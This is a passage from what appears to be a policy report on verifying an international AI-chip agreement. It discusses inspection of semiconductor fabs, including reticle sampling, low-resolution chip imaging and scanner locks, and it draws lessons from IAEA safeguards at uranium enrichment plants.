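Suppose a fab has 50 reticle sets, and the exposure sequence shows that 15 of them belong to processes too old for the agreement to cover. The inspector would need 35 sample chips at first, and one more for each new set. Testing only the sets with large dies would require fewer chips but would miss accelerators made from chiplets.

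The amount of secret information exposed depends on what the laboratory does with the chip. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) describes the most thorough check, a full teardown and comparison with the design layout, which is suited to finding hidden flaws. An inspector who only wants to tell a phone processor from an accelerator needs much less detail.

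A blurred image might be enough to classify a chip. If the laboratory released an image with pixels one micrometre wide, each pixel would cover up to 138 transistors on TSMC's N5 process. The inspector could probably see large blocks of memory and hundreds of repeated processing units, but not how the transistors connect. Some gaming GPUs would still be hard to classify because they contain similar units, and the inspector could ask for a performance test in those cases.

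The same paper proposes a way for laboratories to share analysis tools without sharing designs. A foundry would use a few real microscope images to generate synthetic ones with heavily distorted circuits, then train software on the synthetic images to identify structures in a chip. In the researchers' test, software trained only on synthetic images did better on real images than software trained on the small set of real ones. The foundry could give the trained software to an outside laboratory. This protects the designs in the training images, but the laboratory would still see the chip it was inspecting unless the work took place under joint control.

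Who runs the test also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses making special processors that would enforce rules on AI chips. It recommends that someone other than the manufacturer, ideally an international body or several member states, test them.

It also suggests locking the manufacturing equipment to a single design, so that a representative of the international body would have to authorise any change. In a foundry, the scanner could be set to reject any reticle code that the body hadn't approved. This would stop an undeclared product before production instead of detecting it afterwards, but only if each code matched the pattern on its reticle. It would also let an outside official delay a customer's launch, and a foundry with dozens of products might object to that more than to sharing its records.

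### How inspectors check an enrichment plant

Uranium enrichment plants are the closest precedent for inspecting a factory without learning how its most valuable equipment works. They use centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors and some bombs. The same plant could make material for either, and the centrifuge design is secret, partly because it would help other countries build their own centrifuges.

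States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, inspectors check these declarations by measuring the material, verifying each facility's layout and keeping the facility under surveillance. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge technology and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed that inspectors could enter centrifuge halls at short notice. Inspectors can look for unexpected pipework and measure the uranium without needing to see inside the centrifuges.

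The accounts work because uranium doesn't disappear:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

Suppose a plant receives 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain 711 kg of uranium-235 (0.711%). If the plant enriches its product to 4% and leaves 0.25% in the waste, it should produce 12.3 tonnes of product containing 492 kg of uranium-235 and 87.7 tonnes of waste containing 219 kg. If inspectors find only 12.0 tonnes of product, about 12 kg of uranium-235 is missing. They can also measure the enrichment directly, so they would notice if the plant were making 60% material instead of 4%.

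A fab can keep similar accounts of its blank, unfinished, scrapped and finished wafers, but they balance whether the wafers carry phone processors or AI accelerators. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment and compare it with a fixed limit, but they can't measure product type in this way because it depends partly on how an agreement defines an AI chip.

Secrets are also easier to protect in an enrichment plant than in a fab, because inspectors can measure the uranium without learning how the centrifuge works. In a scanner recipe, the pupil is evidence of the pitch, but it is also know-how that the fab wants to protect. Anonymous reticle codes are closer to the nuclear case, because inspectors can use them to tell that two wafers carry the same chip without learning what the chip is.

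The IAEA's earlier system of nuclear inspections concentrated on the facilities that states declared, and it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and some of the newer agreements also require states to declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to a nuclear site, and open them to inspection. To find unmonitored scanners, inspectors under a chip agreement would need a similar right to enter a building next to a declared fab, even if its owner says it contains no scanners.
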